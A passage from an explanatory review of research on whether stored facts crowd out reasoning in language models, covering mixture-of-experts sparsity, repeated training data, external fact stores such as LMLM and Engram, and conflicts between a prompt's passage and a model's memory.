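Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on TriviaQA and similar tests again rose with a model's total number of weights. On commonsense and math tests, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size.

That comparison puts the mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage because they use far less computation per token. When the researchers instead compared models that predicted new text equally well, the two designs did about equally well on reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models were better at recall. So added experts improved reasoning less, but the study doesn't show that they harmed it.

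One result does suggest that mixture-of-experts models memorize more of the solved problems they train on. The researchers tested models on math problems from their training data and on similar new ones. Above about 159 million weights, the performance gap between the two sets was larger for mixture-of-experts models, even though every model had seen the training problems only once.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, did find that adding experts can lower reasoning scores. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them from mathematical sources. Adding experts steadily improved prediction of the training text and scores on TriviaQA. In models with many active weights, GSM8K scores rose at first and then fell as experts were added, while in models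 with few active weights they kept rising.

GSM8K scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per weight, counting the weights in all the experts. With 125 billion training tokens, the peak falls at about 6 billion weights. A model with 25 billion weights would have 5 tokens per weight, so it would score lower on GSM8K than the 6-billion-weight model but higher on trivia.

Extra training and computation didn't remove the downturn. The researchers trained the models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and, separately, took each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at each problem. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. Removing GSM8K problems and imitations of them from pretraining left the pattern intact before reinforcement learning but changed it somewhat after. Two programming benchmarks showed a similar downturn.

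However, stored facts may not be the cause. Nakamura and colleagues think that spreading the same tokens over more experts leaves each expert with too little training, and that reasoning also needs more active computation. They produced a similar split between recall and reasoning without adding storage. Among models that fit the training text equally well, those trained with a lower learning rate and smaller starting weights were better at reasoning and about the same at recall.

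Training on more data can also improve recall much more than reasoning. When the researchers trained one model on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its recall improved a lot but its GSM8K score rose only slightly. They attribute the small GSM8K gain to the extra text, which was mostly general web pages. With enough suitable data, they expect the best number of experts to be higher, even for reasoning.

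The two studies disagree about what counts as reasoning. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text. Jelassi and colleagues count it as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorization and find that scores on it improve with every added expert. The evidence for a decline in reasoning is therefore limited to mathematics and programming.

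Developers who measure only how well a model predicts text could miss the decline. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that using a smaller fraction of the experts for each token lowered the achievable training loss at every computing budget it examined.

### A small amount of text repeated many times

Experiments with repeated text test the competition for space more directly, because researchers can control how much a model can gain by memorizing the text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of these tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small sample repeated many times.

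A model with 800 million weights did worst when it saw a sample of 0.1% of the training tokens 100 times, so that the repeats made up 10% of its training. It then predicted new text only about as well as a normal model half its size. Leaving out that 10% would have done much less harm.

The researchers explain this with some rough arithmetic. A normal 800-million-weight model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a 400-million-weight model has about 2.2. Memorized text has a loss near zero. If the larger model memorizes the repeated 10% but gets as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is

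0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This average is slightly below 2.0, and training rewards a lower average. A model can therefore improve on the training measure while getting considerably worse at new text.

Repetition did the most damage when a medium-sized sample was repeated a moderate number of times. The researchers hypothesize that the model can memorize such a sample, but only by using much of its capacity. By their account, a large sample seen only a few times is hard to memorize, so the model mostly doesn't, while a tiny sample seen thousands of times is easy to memorize but takes up little capacity. They didn't measure how many weights the memorized text occupied.

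Repeated training data particularly damaged models' ability to copy text from earlier in their input, a simple skill that doesn't depend on stored content. The researchers gave models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size trained without repetition, although their general performance fell no more than if they had been 15% smaller. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a token and help copy what came next, also worked less well.

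The study by Hernandez and colleagues is the best evidence so far that memorizing passages can harm a general ability, in this case copying from the prompt. Copying is useful for reading comprehension, but it is much simpler than solving a math problem, and the study didn't test multi-step reasoning.

Some of the damage from repeated data was reversible. When half the training data was repeated, at the most harmful level of repetition, an 800-million-weight model performed like one a tenth of its size. After fine-tuning on unique Python code, it performed like a model about 1.6 times smaller than one trained on the code from scratch. It had also forgotten most of the repeated text.

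### Repeating the whole training set

Developers are running short of new text, so many now repeat some or all of their training data. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, kept the total amount of training the same and varied how much of it was repetition. For example, they trained a dense model with 80 million weights on a total of 1.6 billion tokens. In the eight-pass version, this total consisted of 200 million distinct tokens repeated eight times.

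The dense model could train on the same data about eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active weights began to degrade at four passes. They were still better than dense models at 16 passes, but worse at 32. The harm from repetition depended on total weights, as one would expect if extra storage makes memorization easier. With enough repetition, the models predicted their training text almost perfectly but got worse at predicting new text.

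Dropout, which sets random parts of a network's activity to zero during training, greatly reduced the problem. With strong enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after 64 passes. But dropout made results worse when there was little repetition, and no method worked as well as new text.

Repeating text can still be worthwhile if the text is better. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which up to ten passes through heavily filtered text could beat one pass through a collection ten times larger. But Jha and colleagues found that one pass through unfiltered web pages was better than 32 passes through a carefully filtered selection.

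Jha and colleagues mostly measured how well models predict new text, and found similar trends on other tests. The table compares these results with those for model size and added experts.

| What increases | Memorization and recall | Reasoning or new text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of tiny models (Barron and White) | Recall of capitals jumps to 100% at the second size | Success on four left-out problems drops to zero at the same size |
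| Number of experts (Jelassi and colleagues) | Keeps rising | Rises less and tends to level off |
| Number of experts, with 125 billion training tokens (Nakamura and colleagues) | Keeps rising | In models with many active weights, math scores rise, then fall below about 20 tokens per weight |
| Repeats of a small sample (Hernandez and colleagues) | The model memorizes the sample | Prediction of new text is worst at a middle dose, then partly recovers |
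| Passes through all the data (Jha and colleagues) | Training text becomes almost perfectly predictable | Little loss up to about eight passes in dense models; loss starts at about four with experts |

### Repeating facts without repeating passages

Eight passes through the data are far fewer than the 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to store 2 bits of facts per weight. But in their main experiment, each exposure to a fact usually came in a new biography of the same person, with different sentences in a different order, rather than in a repeated passage.

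Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on one fixed biography per person, repeated 1,000 times. These models stored slightly fewer bits per weight than models trained on rewritten biographies, because they used some of their capacity to store the wording. They had already found that models trained on fixed biographies can hardly use the facts to answer questions. Rewriting a text is therefore better than repeating it, both for storing facts and for using them.

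Verbatim memorization needs repetition for another reason: training on other text can work against it. Eichin and colleagues studied 32 passages of each type and found that, for memorized passages with more than five copies, other text tended to push the weights in the wrong direction, so the model needed to see the passage again to keep it. For rarer memorized passages, other text had almost no effect on average, which may be why a few copies were enough. Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of extracting a passage rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 to 100 copies adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

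Developers routinely remove duplicates from training text. According to the survey by Gan and colleagues, this reduces verbatim memorization and its privacy risks, and often improves performance on new text. The survey also describes SoftDedup, a method that gives duplicated text less weight instead of deleting it, because deletion can lose information. Removing every page that restates a fact could also leave a model with too few exposures to learn that fact.

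Text that appears too rarely in training can also reduce how many other facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed biographies that appeared 100 times with seven times as many tokens about people who rarely appeared more than once. The model's capacity for facts in the repeated biographies fell by a factor of 20. When the extra text instead described just 1,000 people repeatedly in different words, that capacity didn't fall.

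Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address such as wikipedia.org, which could help a model learn what sources contain facts worth storing.

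## Keeping facts outside the model's main network

If stored facts take up space that a model could use for reasoning, moving them elsewhere should make it reason better. Several groups have built models that make this testable. Some keep facts in a database that people can read and edit, while others keep them in extra weights that the model uses only when they seem relevant.

### A database the model learns to consult

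In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look facts up instead of memorizing them. They call such a model an LMLM, which the same group later expanded as "limited memory language model".

The researchers treat a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. GPT-4o marked facts like this in a small set of passages. They used a cleaned-up version of these annotations to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which then marked the facts in all the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

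Suppose the original text is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." With a lookup added, it becomes something like

Napoleon was born on (LOOK UP Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The date now appears twice, once as the database's reply and once as ordinary text. Training leaves the reply out of the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens except database replies and the markers that close them

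The model therefore learns to start a lookup after "born on", write "Napoleon" and "birth date", and copy the returned date into the sentence. This copy of the date counts toward the loss, but the model can predict it by copying, so training does little to make it store the date. General knowledge, such as the fact that people have birth dates, stays in the weights.

The trained model writes "Napoleon was born on" and then the query. A program finds the database entry closest in meaning to the query and inserts its value, and the model continues the text. If no entry is close enough, the program inserts "unknown".

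### More accurate facts, similar language skills

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs, with 124 to 382 million parameters, and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size and design trained on the same text without lookups. When the LMLMs generated their own queries, their perplexity on new Wikipedia text was on average 1.98 points lower than that of the ordinary models.

Some of that improvement is automatic. The measure counts the date in the sentence, which the model has just received, but not the work of asking for it. The researchers therefore also calculated

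normalized perplexity = exp(total loss on the text and the queries ÷ number of tokens in the original text)

The LMLMs were better on this measure too. Writing a query and copying the reply was easier for them than predicting the fact from memory.

The table shows the results for the largest pair. FactScore is the percentage of statements in model-written biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx measures how well a model completes factual sentences.

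| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM | LMLM without its database |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Language understanding, average of five tests | 37.7 | 37.8 | not reported |

On FactScore, the LMLM scored close to the 34.0 of Llama 2 7B, a model about 18 times its size. Without the database, the LMLM did worse than the ordinary model, so training had kept at least some facts out of its weights.

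Language understanding barely changed, with the LMLM's average 0 to 0.7 points higher across the four pairs. These tests could hardly have shown a larger gain, because random guessing would score 30.7 and none of them requires a long calculation. Zhao and colleagues included them to check that moving facts out of the main network did no harm, and they describe complex reasoning as an open challenge that may need larger models.

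Keeping facts in a database may also have freed little space in the network. The ordinary model's FactScore was barely higher than that of the LMLM without its database, which suggests that the ordinary model hadn't stored many of these facts either. Both models went through the text only eight times, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 100 exposures to store one bit of facts per weight.

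*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) improved the lookups. (This is Yair Feldman, not the Vitaly Feldman of the long-tail argument.) Its database holds short phrases instead of rigid triplets, and the query is a list of numbers taken from inside the model at the moment of the lookup, so the model doesn't have to put the query into words. With 360 million parameters, it answered 31.4% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 15.6% for an LMLM of the older kind and 7.5% for an ordinary model. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a version trained on more text scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger commercial model from 2025. That result compares looking facts up with remembering them, so it doesn't show which model reasons better. Language understanding was again about the same as in ordinary models.

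### Engram's table of word sequences

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, took a different approach. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, they added a very large table of learned vectors, called Engram, to a mixture-of-experts model.

They started from the observation that models spend several layers working out what a familiar phrase refers to, although a table could supply this information in one step. In an earlier study they cite, a model processing the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented Wales as a country in its first two layers, a royal title in the fourth and fifth, and Diana herself only in the sixth.

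At each token, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three. If each word is one token, the sequences at "Wales" are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". Engram ignores differences such as capitalization, then uses a fixed formula called a hash function to turn each sequence into a row number.

There are about a quadrillion possible three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. To avoid confusing them, Engram uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight. Engram then joins the 16 rows into a single vector.

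The same words can mean different things, so the model also checks whether the retrieved vector fits the context:

gate = σ(h · k ÷ √d)

Here h is the model's current representation of the text, k is a transformed copy of the retrieved vector, and d is the number of entries in each. The model rescales h and k first. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so matches of 2 and −2 give gates of 0.88 and 0.12. The model multiplies the retrieved information by the gate and adds the result to the residual stream.

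An LMLM has to generate a query to look up a fact, but Engram looks up every sequence automatically. The rows of Engram's table are weights adjusted during training, so nobody can correct a date by editing the table. Adding rows requires almost no extra computation, because the model still reads the same number of them per token. A table with 100 billion weights, kept in the computer's ordinary memory, slowed text generation by less than 3%.

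### How much of the model should be a table?

Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a model's inactive weights, those it doesn't use for a given token, between experts and table rows:

weights for experts = ρ × inactive weights

weights for the table = (1 − ρ) × inactive weights

The experiments kept the total weights, active weights and training computation the same, and varied only the table's share of the inactive weights. In models with 9.9 billion weights, of which 993 million were active, the loss on new text was 1.7248 with no table and fell to 1.7109 when the table had about 20% of the inactive weights. The loss rose again with larger tables, and at about 60% the model was roughly as good as one with no table. Smaller models, with 5.7 billion weights, showed a similar pattern, and the best share for the table was 20 to 25% at both sizes.

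Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for each side of the curve. Without a table, the model uses computation to rebuild fixed phrases. With too few experts, it lacks context-dependent processing, which a table can't replace.

The improvement at the bottom of the curve is small, equivalent to about 1.4% lower perplexity. The curve also measures only how well the models predict text. Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts could improve prediction while lowering math scores, so the best split for reasoning might be different.

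### Gains on knowledge, reasoning, code and math

For their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained three models on 262 billion tokens. The baseline had 26.7 billion weights and 72 experts per layer, plus two that were always active. The first Engram model had the same number of weights, with 5.7 billion of them in a table, and 55 experts instead of 72. A larger version also had 55 experts, but its table had 18.5 billion weights. All three models used 3.8 billion weights per token. The results table shows their scores as percentages.

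| Test | What it mainly tests | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | Recall of rarer facts | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP | Reading, with some arithmetic | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
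| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| GSM8K | School math | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH | Competition math | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

Cheng and colleagues had expected a memory to help with knowledge, and were more surprised that scores rose by 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning, but only 3 on MMLU, which tests knowledge. The gap was wider on tests of pure recall, where the smaller table added only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. But reasoning tests didn't always gain the most. The largest gain was 7.5 points on CCPM, a test of matching classical Chinese poetry, where a table of short phrases ought to help. Some of the other gains amount to only a few problems. Three points on HumanEval is five problems out of 164, and four of those five disappeared with the larger table.

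The researchers attribute the reasoning gains to Engram making the network effectively deeper. If the early layers don't have to identify the Princess of Wales, the model has more layers left for the rest of the problem. Using the logit lens, they found that predictions read from the early layers were closer to the final prediction in the Engram models than in the baseline. They also compared how the two models represented the names of people, places and other entities, and found that layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline.

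In a smaller, 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2 and became less useful the deeper it was placed, which fits the explanation that the table reduces the work the early layers have to do.

Cheng and colleagues also think the table frees attention from handling neighboring words, so it can cover more distant text. They compared an Engram model with a baseline that predicted ordinary text equally well, after training both on long documents. The Engram model scored 97.0% at finding several items hidden in a long prompt, while the baseline scored 84.2%. At following a chain of variable assignments, the Engram model scored 87.2% and the baseline 77.0%.

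This evidence shows that the Engram models recognize names earlier. It doesn't show that they use the spare layers to reason, which would require an experiment that gives those layers something else to do. *Lngram* (2026), which presents a similar lookup system, also attributes better reasoning to better use of depth. The module in *NGM* (2026) builds vectors for word sequences from the vocabulary vectors a model already has, with no training and no new weights. The paper still reports substantial gains in programming and complex reasoning, so such gains don't have to come from storing more facts.

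### Was it the table or the smaller number of experts?

In the main comparison, the Engram model has both a table and fewer experts than the baseline. Cheng and colleagues' baseline had only about 10 training tokens per weight, half the number at which math scores peaked in Nakamura and colleagues' study, so it may have had too many experts for math. Cutting them from 72 to 55 might have raised the math scores even without a table. The main comparison doesn't include a model with 55 experts and no table, which would test this.

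The two Engram models differ only in the size of the table, so they make a cleaner comparison. The larger table added 2 points on GSM8K and 1.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, about the same as on the two recall tests. It made no difference on MATH, and the HumanEval score fell. Cheng and colleagues think the larger table needed more training. The comparison suggests that a bigger table helps some kinds of reasoning, but less consistently than the headline results imply.

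### Engram moves facts but doesn't remove them

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, it kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests, with TriviaQA the worst affected, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. This probably overstates the table's role, because the model was never trained to work without it, and switching it off also removes ordinary phrases that later layers rely on. But reading comprehension fell much less under the same disruption, so at least part of the damage was specific to facts.

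Engram's results support the claim that it helps to store common phrases and names where the model can look them up with little computation. They don't support Karpathy's broader idea that models would think better with less memory, because the Engram model has as many weights as the baseline, contains plenty of facts, and answers slightly more trivia questions correctly.

Whether this kind of lookup memory helps may depend on the task. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, added one to Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. With the memory, Qwen3-8B put the steps of laboratory procedures in the right order 43% of the time, up from 39%. But when they also fine-tuned the model, its accuracy on questions about such procedures was 39% with the memory and 60% without it. They then added a router that turns the memory on or off and adjusts its strength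 based on features of the question. This raised accuracy to 61%. The Qwen models were first trained without a memory, so they may have used it less well than a model trained with one from the start.

### Memories for each topic

Apple's system comes closer to testing whether moving facts out helps the main network. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, split each topic into 16 narrower ones, and repeated the split twice. They gave topics their own blocks of weights. For a question about chemistry, for example, the model fetches a block for a broad scientific topic and smaller blocks for narrower topics within it, and adds them to its MLP layers.

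The main network, called the anchor, trains on everything, while each memory block trains only on documents about its topic, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite rare facts. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for 17% of the least-mentioned chemical elements. Accuracy was 83% with fetched memories about a tenth of the model's size.

The results from the 410-million-parameter model are the most informative about whether keeping facts outside the main network relieves it. The researchers also trained a generic block, the same size as the fetched ones, that the model could use for any topic. The table compares average scores on two groups of tests. The "common knowledge" tests mostly require reading a passage or using context, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. The "specific knowledge" tests include TriviaQA and science questions.

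| Model | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same number of training tokens | 53.2 | 41.1 |
| Anchor with the generic block | 55.5 | 41.8 |
| Anchor with fetched memories | 56.1 | 45.9 |

Even without its topic memories, the anchor did 2.3 points better than the ordinary model on common knowledge. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that storing rare facts in the memories left more of the anchor's capacity for common knowledge. This is the most direct sign from any of these systems that offloading facts improves the main network. But the researchers call the result preliminary, and it could have other causes. The generic block made the model about 12% larger, and the anchor was trained in two stages while the ordinary model was trained in one.

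None of these tests requires long reasoning, and the researchers leave improvements in reasoning to future work. When they attached memories to finished models such as Llama 3.2 1B and kept the original weights fixed, specific knowledge improved by about 4 points, while common knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers suspect the training data is the reason, because the original models had trained on more carefully chosen text. The result would also make sense if the benefit came from freeing space in the network during training, since a network with fixed weights can't use that space.

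Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, also left the main model unchanged. They trained a second network to imitate a search through 207 billion tokens of text for passages like the current one, and to predict what came next in them. The two networks read the same prompt, and the system mixes their predictions:

final probability = (1 − α) × main model's probability + α × memory's probability

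A 410-million-parameter Pythia model with a 6.9-billion-parameter memory averaged 37.34% on 17 tests, slightly more than the 37.24% of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that memory and reasoning don't have to share one set of weights. However, the memory started out as a copy of Pythia 6.9B, which scores 36.30% by itself. Most of the combined system's ability, including any ability to reason, could come from that model.

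Adding the same memory to Pythia 6.9B raised its TriviaQA score from 22.2% to 25.6% but left its score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, at 23.0%. LogiQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Since the model did no better than that with or without the memory, the test could reveal little about the memory's effect on reasoning.

*HRM-Text* (2026) starts with a compact model that does well on GSM8K and MATH without the broad factual knowledge that usually comes from training on trillions of tokens. It proposes connecting such a model to an outside store of facts but doesn't test the combination.

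### Knowing what to look up

A model that looks up facts by writing queries must already have learned enough to write the right ones. Someone planning a patient's breakfast won't look up whether grapefruit interacts with the drug simvastatin unless they already suspect that it might. If a model has stored the interaction in its weights, the drug's name may be enough to trigger recall. An Engram row for the name might also supply the interaction. But an LMLM has to write a query, so it must have learned that foods can interact with drugs and must identify this interaction as worth checking.

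LMLMs do keep some of this knowledge. The training loss excludes the database's replies but includes the queries, so the model learns which queries make sense for a footballer or an emperor. It can still write poor queries. While writing a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-parameter LMLM looked up the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote that he had joined in 2013, a year the database had not provided.

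Zhao and colleagues also helped trigger their models' lookups by forcing one at the blank in each T-REx sentence and making the lookup markers more probable when the models wrote biographies. Yair Feldman and colleagues found that forcing their newer model to do a lookup before answering, while letting it form its own query, raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of its remaining errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and some came from not looking anything up. It rarely misused a correct fact that it had retrieved.

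Those questions name their subject and ask for one fact about it, which makes a good query fairly easy to write. The same is true of many questions in *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026), where a 2-billion-parameter model searches a store of encyclopedia-style articles written by larger models. Its accuracy on three sets of mostly factual questions rose from 20–33% to 60–84%. A multi-hop question is harder because the model has to work out the first query, then use the reply to decide on the next one. Zhao and colleagues say LMLMs can't currently answer such questions, and that retrieving whole passages suits these questions better. A passage can supply a fact the model didn't search for, provided the model reads it carefully.

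## Reading a passage when the model already remembers the text or the facts

When a prompt includes a passage, the model may already have stored facts about the same subject, or even the passage itself. Deleting much of OLMo's factual recall barely lowered its open-book scores, so a model doesn't seem to need most of its stored facts to read a passage. But the passages in that test presumably matched what the model remembered. To see whether memory interferes with reading, researchers have to use passages that contradict what the model remembers.

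### Changing a name in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answer a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same kind. In one passage, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", so that the United States declares war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany", though a model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan".

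The researchers used only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then calculated

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model gets 100 questions right before the change. Afterwards it gives the original answer to 20, the substituted answer to 48, and something else to 32. Its ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 48), or about 29%. The 32 other answers don't count, although the change made the model fail those questions too. In the real experiments the group of other answers was large, and the main model rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time.

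That model was a version of Google's T5, fine-tuned on questions that people had typed into a search engine. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its fine-tuning data, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared there, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The model was therefore mostly repeating answers it had memorized during fine-tuning, not facts from pretraining. Larger models did this more, with the ratio on the familiar questions rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

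The fine-tuning had encouraged this behavior. Each question came with a passage from a search system, and some passages didn't contain the answer, which rewarded the model for ignoring the passages. When the researchers used passages that always contained the answer, the ratio became very small.

Another remedy, which takes fewer resources, is to add altered passages to the fine-tuning data, with the substituted name as the correct answer. This cut the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a set of news questions, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the fine-tuning questions. Memorized answers had apparently interfered with reading new passages, though the extra training examples may have helped by themselves.

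A swapped name can also make a passage inconsistent, since the rest of the text still describes Germany. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they could find the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes later researchers who raised this objection and instead had language models write coherent passages supporting a false answer. It also notes that most of these experiments cover only cases where the model's memory is correct. When the memory is wrong or out of date, following the passage is an improvement.

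### How often newer models give the remembered answer

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. On average, the models gave the real capital 30% of the time. They gave a country's real official language 58% of the time and a company's real headquarters 7% of the time.

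A low figure can mean that a model doesn't remember the answer, rather than that it preferred the prompt. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models, for example, couldn't name any of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt. Larger models remember more, which may partly explain why they gave the remembered answer more often. Facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest one, Qwen3-32B.

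The wording of the question sometimes mattered more than any of this. Replacing the question with the sentence opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by 95 percentage points, so the model doesn't consistently favor either its memory or the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues presented the false information in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens instead of a single sentence, all 31 models followed it more often, typically by 19 points.

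Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on larger commercial and open models, using 450 questions from PopQA. The test uses false statements, such as one that names the wrong director for a film. In the first version, the model is given the statement and then the question. In the second, it answers the question from memory and is then given the statement, introduced as a conflicting new source. A third version, with 100 of the questions, tells the model to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. The table shows each model's accuracy with no statement, followed by the percentage of the time it gave the false answer in each version.

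| Model | Correct from memory | Statement, then question | After answering from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

These models almost always followed a lone false statement, the opposite of what Longpre and colleagues saw in T5. Not knowing the right answer, which the first column suggests was common, doesn't seem to explain this for GPT-5.5. In a variant where the prompt reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false statement on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. Only Llama was clearly more likely to keep its earlier answer when that answer was correct.

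After answering from memory, models were less likely to switch to a false answer when the fact was well known. Claude switched on 95% of the most obscure questions and 72% of the best-known ones. DeepSeek's low figure in that column may be misleading, because about a quarter of its responses gave neither answer.

Instructions had the largest effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. The three commercial models could also ignore the document when asked to, so they followed it mostly by default, not because they had lost the fact.

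### Harder passages and plausible errors

A one-sentence statement containing the answer hardly tests reading. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), the models read longer passages and chose among four answers. Memory interfered even when the instructions ruled out using it. The researchers first found the answer each model gave from memory, for example that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. They then wrote or selected passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves), or contradicted it absurdly (a dance party did).

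Copying a sentence from the passage was about equally easy in all three cases. But when the models had to answer questions using only the passage, they all did worse if the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its beliefs. The answer often didn't appear word for word in the passage, so the models had to infer it, which gives stored beliefs more chance to influence the result.

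GPT-5.2 also had trouble ignoring a passage when told to rely on its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switched answers had failed to follow its instructions but hadn't necessarily said anything false.

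The same interference can distort the scoring of reading tests, because researchers often have a language model compare answers with a reference answer. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommends motor oil for toothache, and the question is whether someone can treat a toothache at home. The reference answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked a matching answer wrong because the remedies listed in that answer were dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the humans agreed with each other.

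### Whole books in the weights

A model may have memorized the text of a famous passage as well as the facts in it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measured memorization of text for 200 books and 14 models. The researchers moved through each book about ten characters at a time, each time giving a model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In books published after a model's training, almost nothing reached that threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

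Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but the share varied widely from book to book. Passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book, and passages it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 91%. Given the first few words of the first chapter, the model could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. It had also memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*.

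Popularity explains part of the difference. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025, *Memorization*) used Llama 3 70B to rebuild a close copy of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the book's first 500 tokens. In a related model, they found a correlation of 0.5 between how much of a book they could extract and how many ratings it had on Goodreads. Popular books probably have more copies in the training data.

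None of this measures understanding, since a model that can recite *1984* may or may not be able to explain why Winston Smith gives in. But when a comprehension test uses a famous book, we can't assume that the model found its answers in the passage.

### Fictional characters under new names

*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) examines this problem using television shows, films and novels. It borrows psychology's distinction between verbatim memory, for exact wording, and gist memory, for meaning. A model with verbatim memory of a script can identify a speaker by recalling the name printed before the line, while a model with gist memory can recognize that the speaker sounds like a character it knows.

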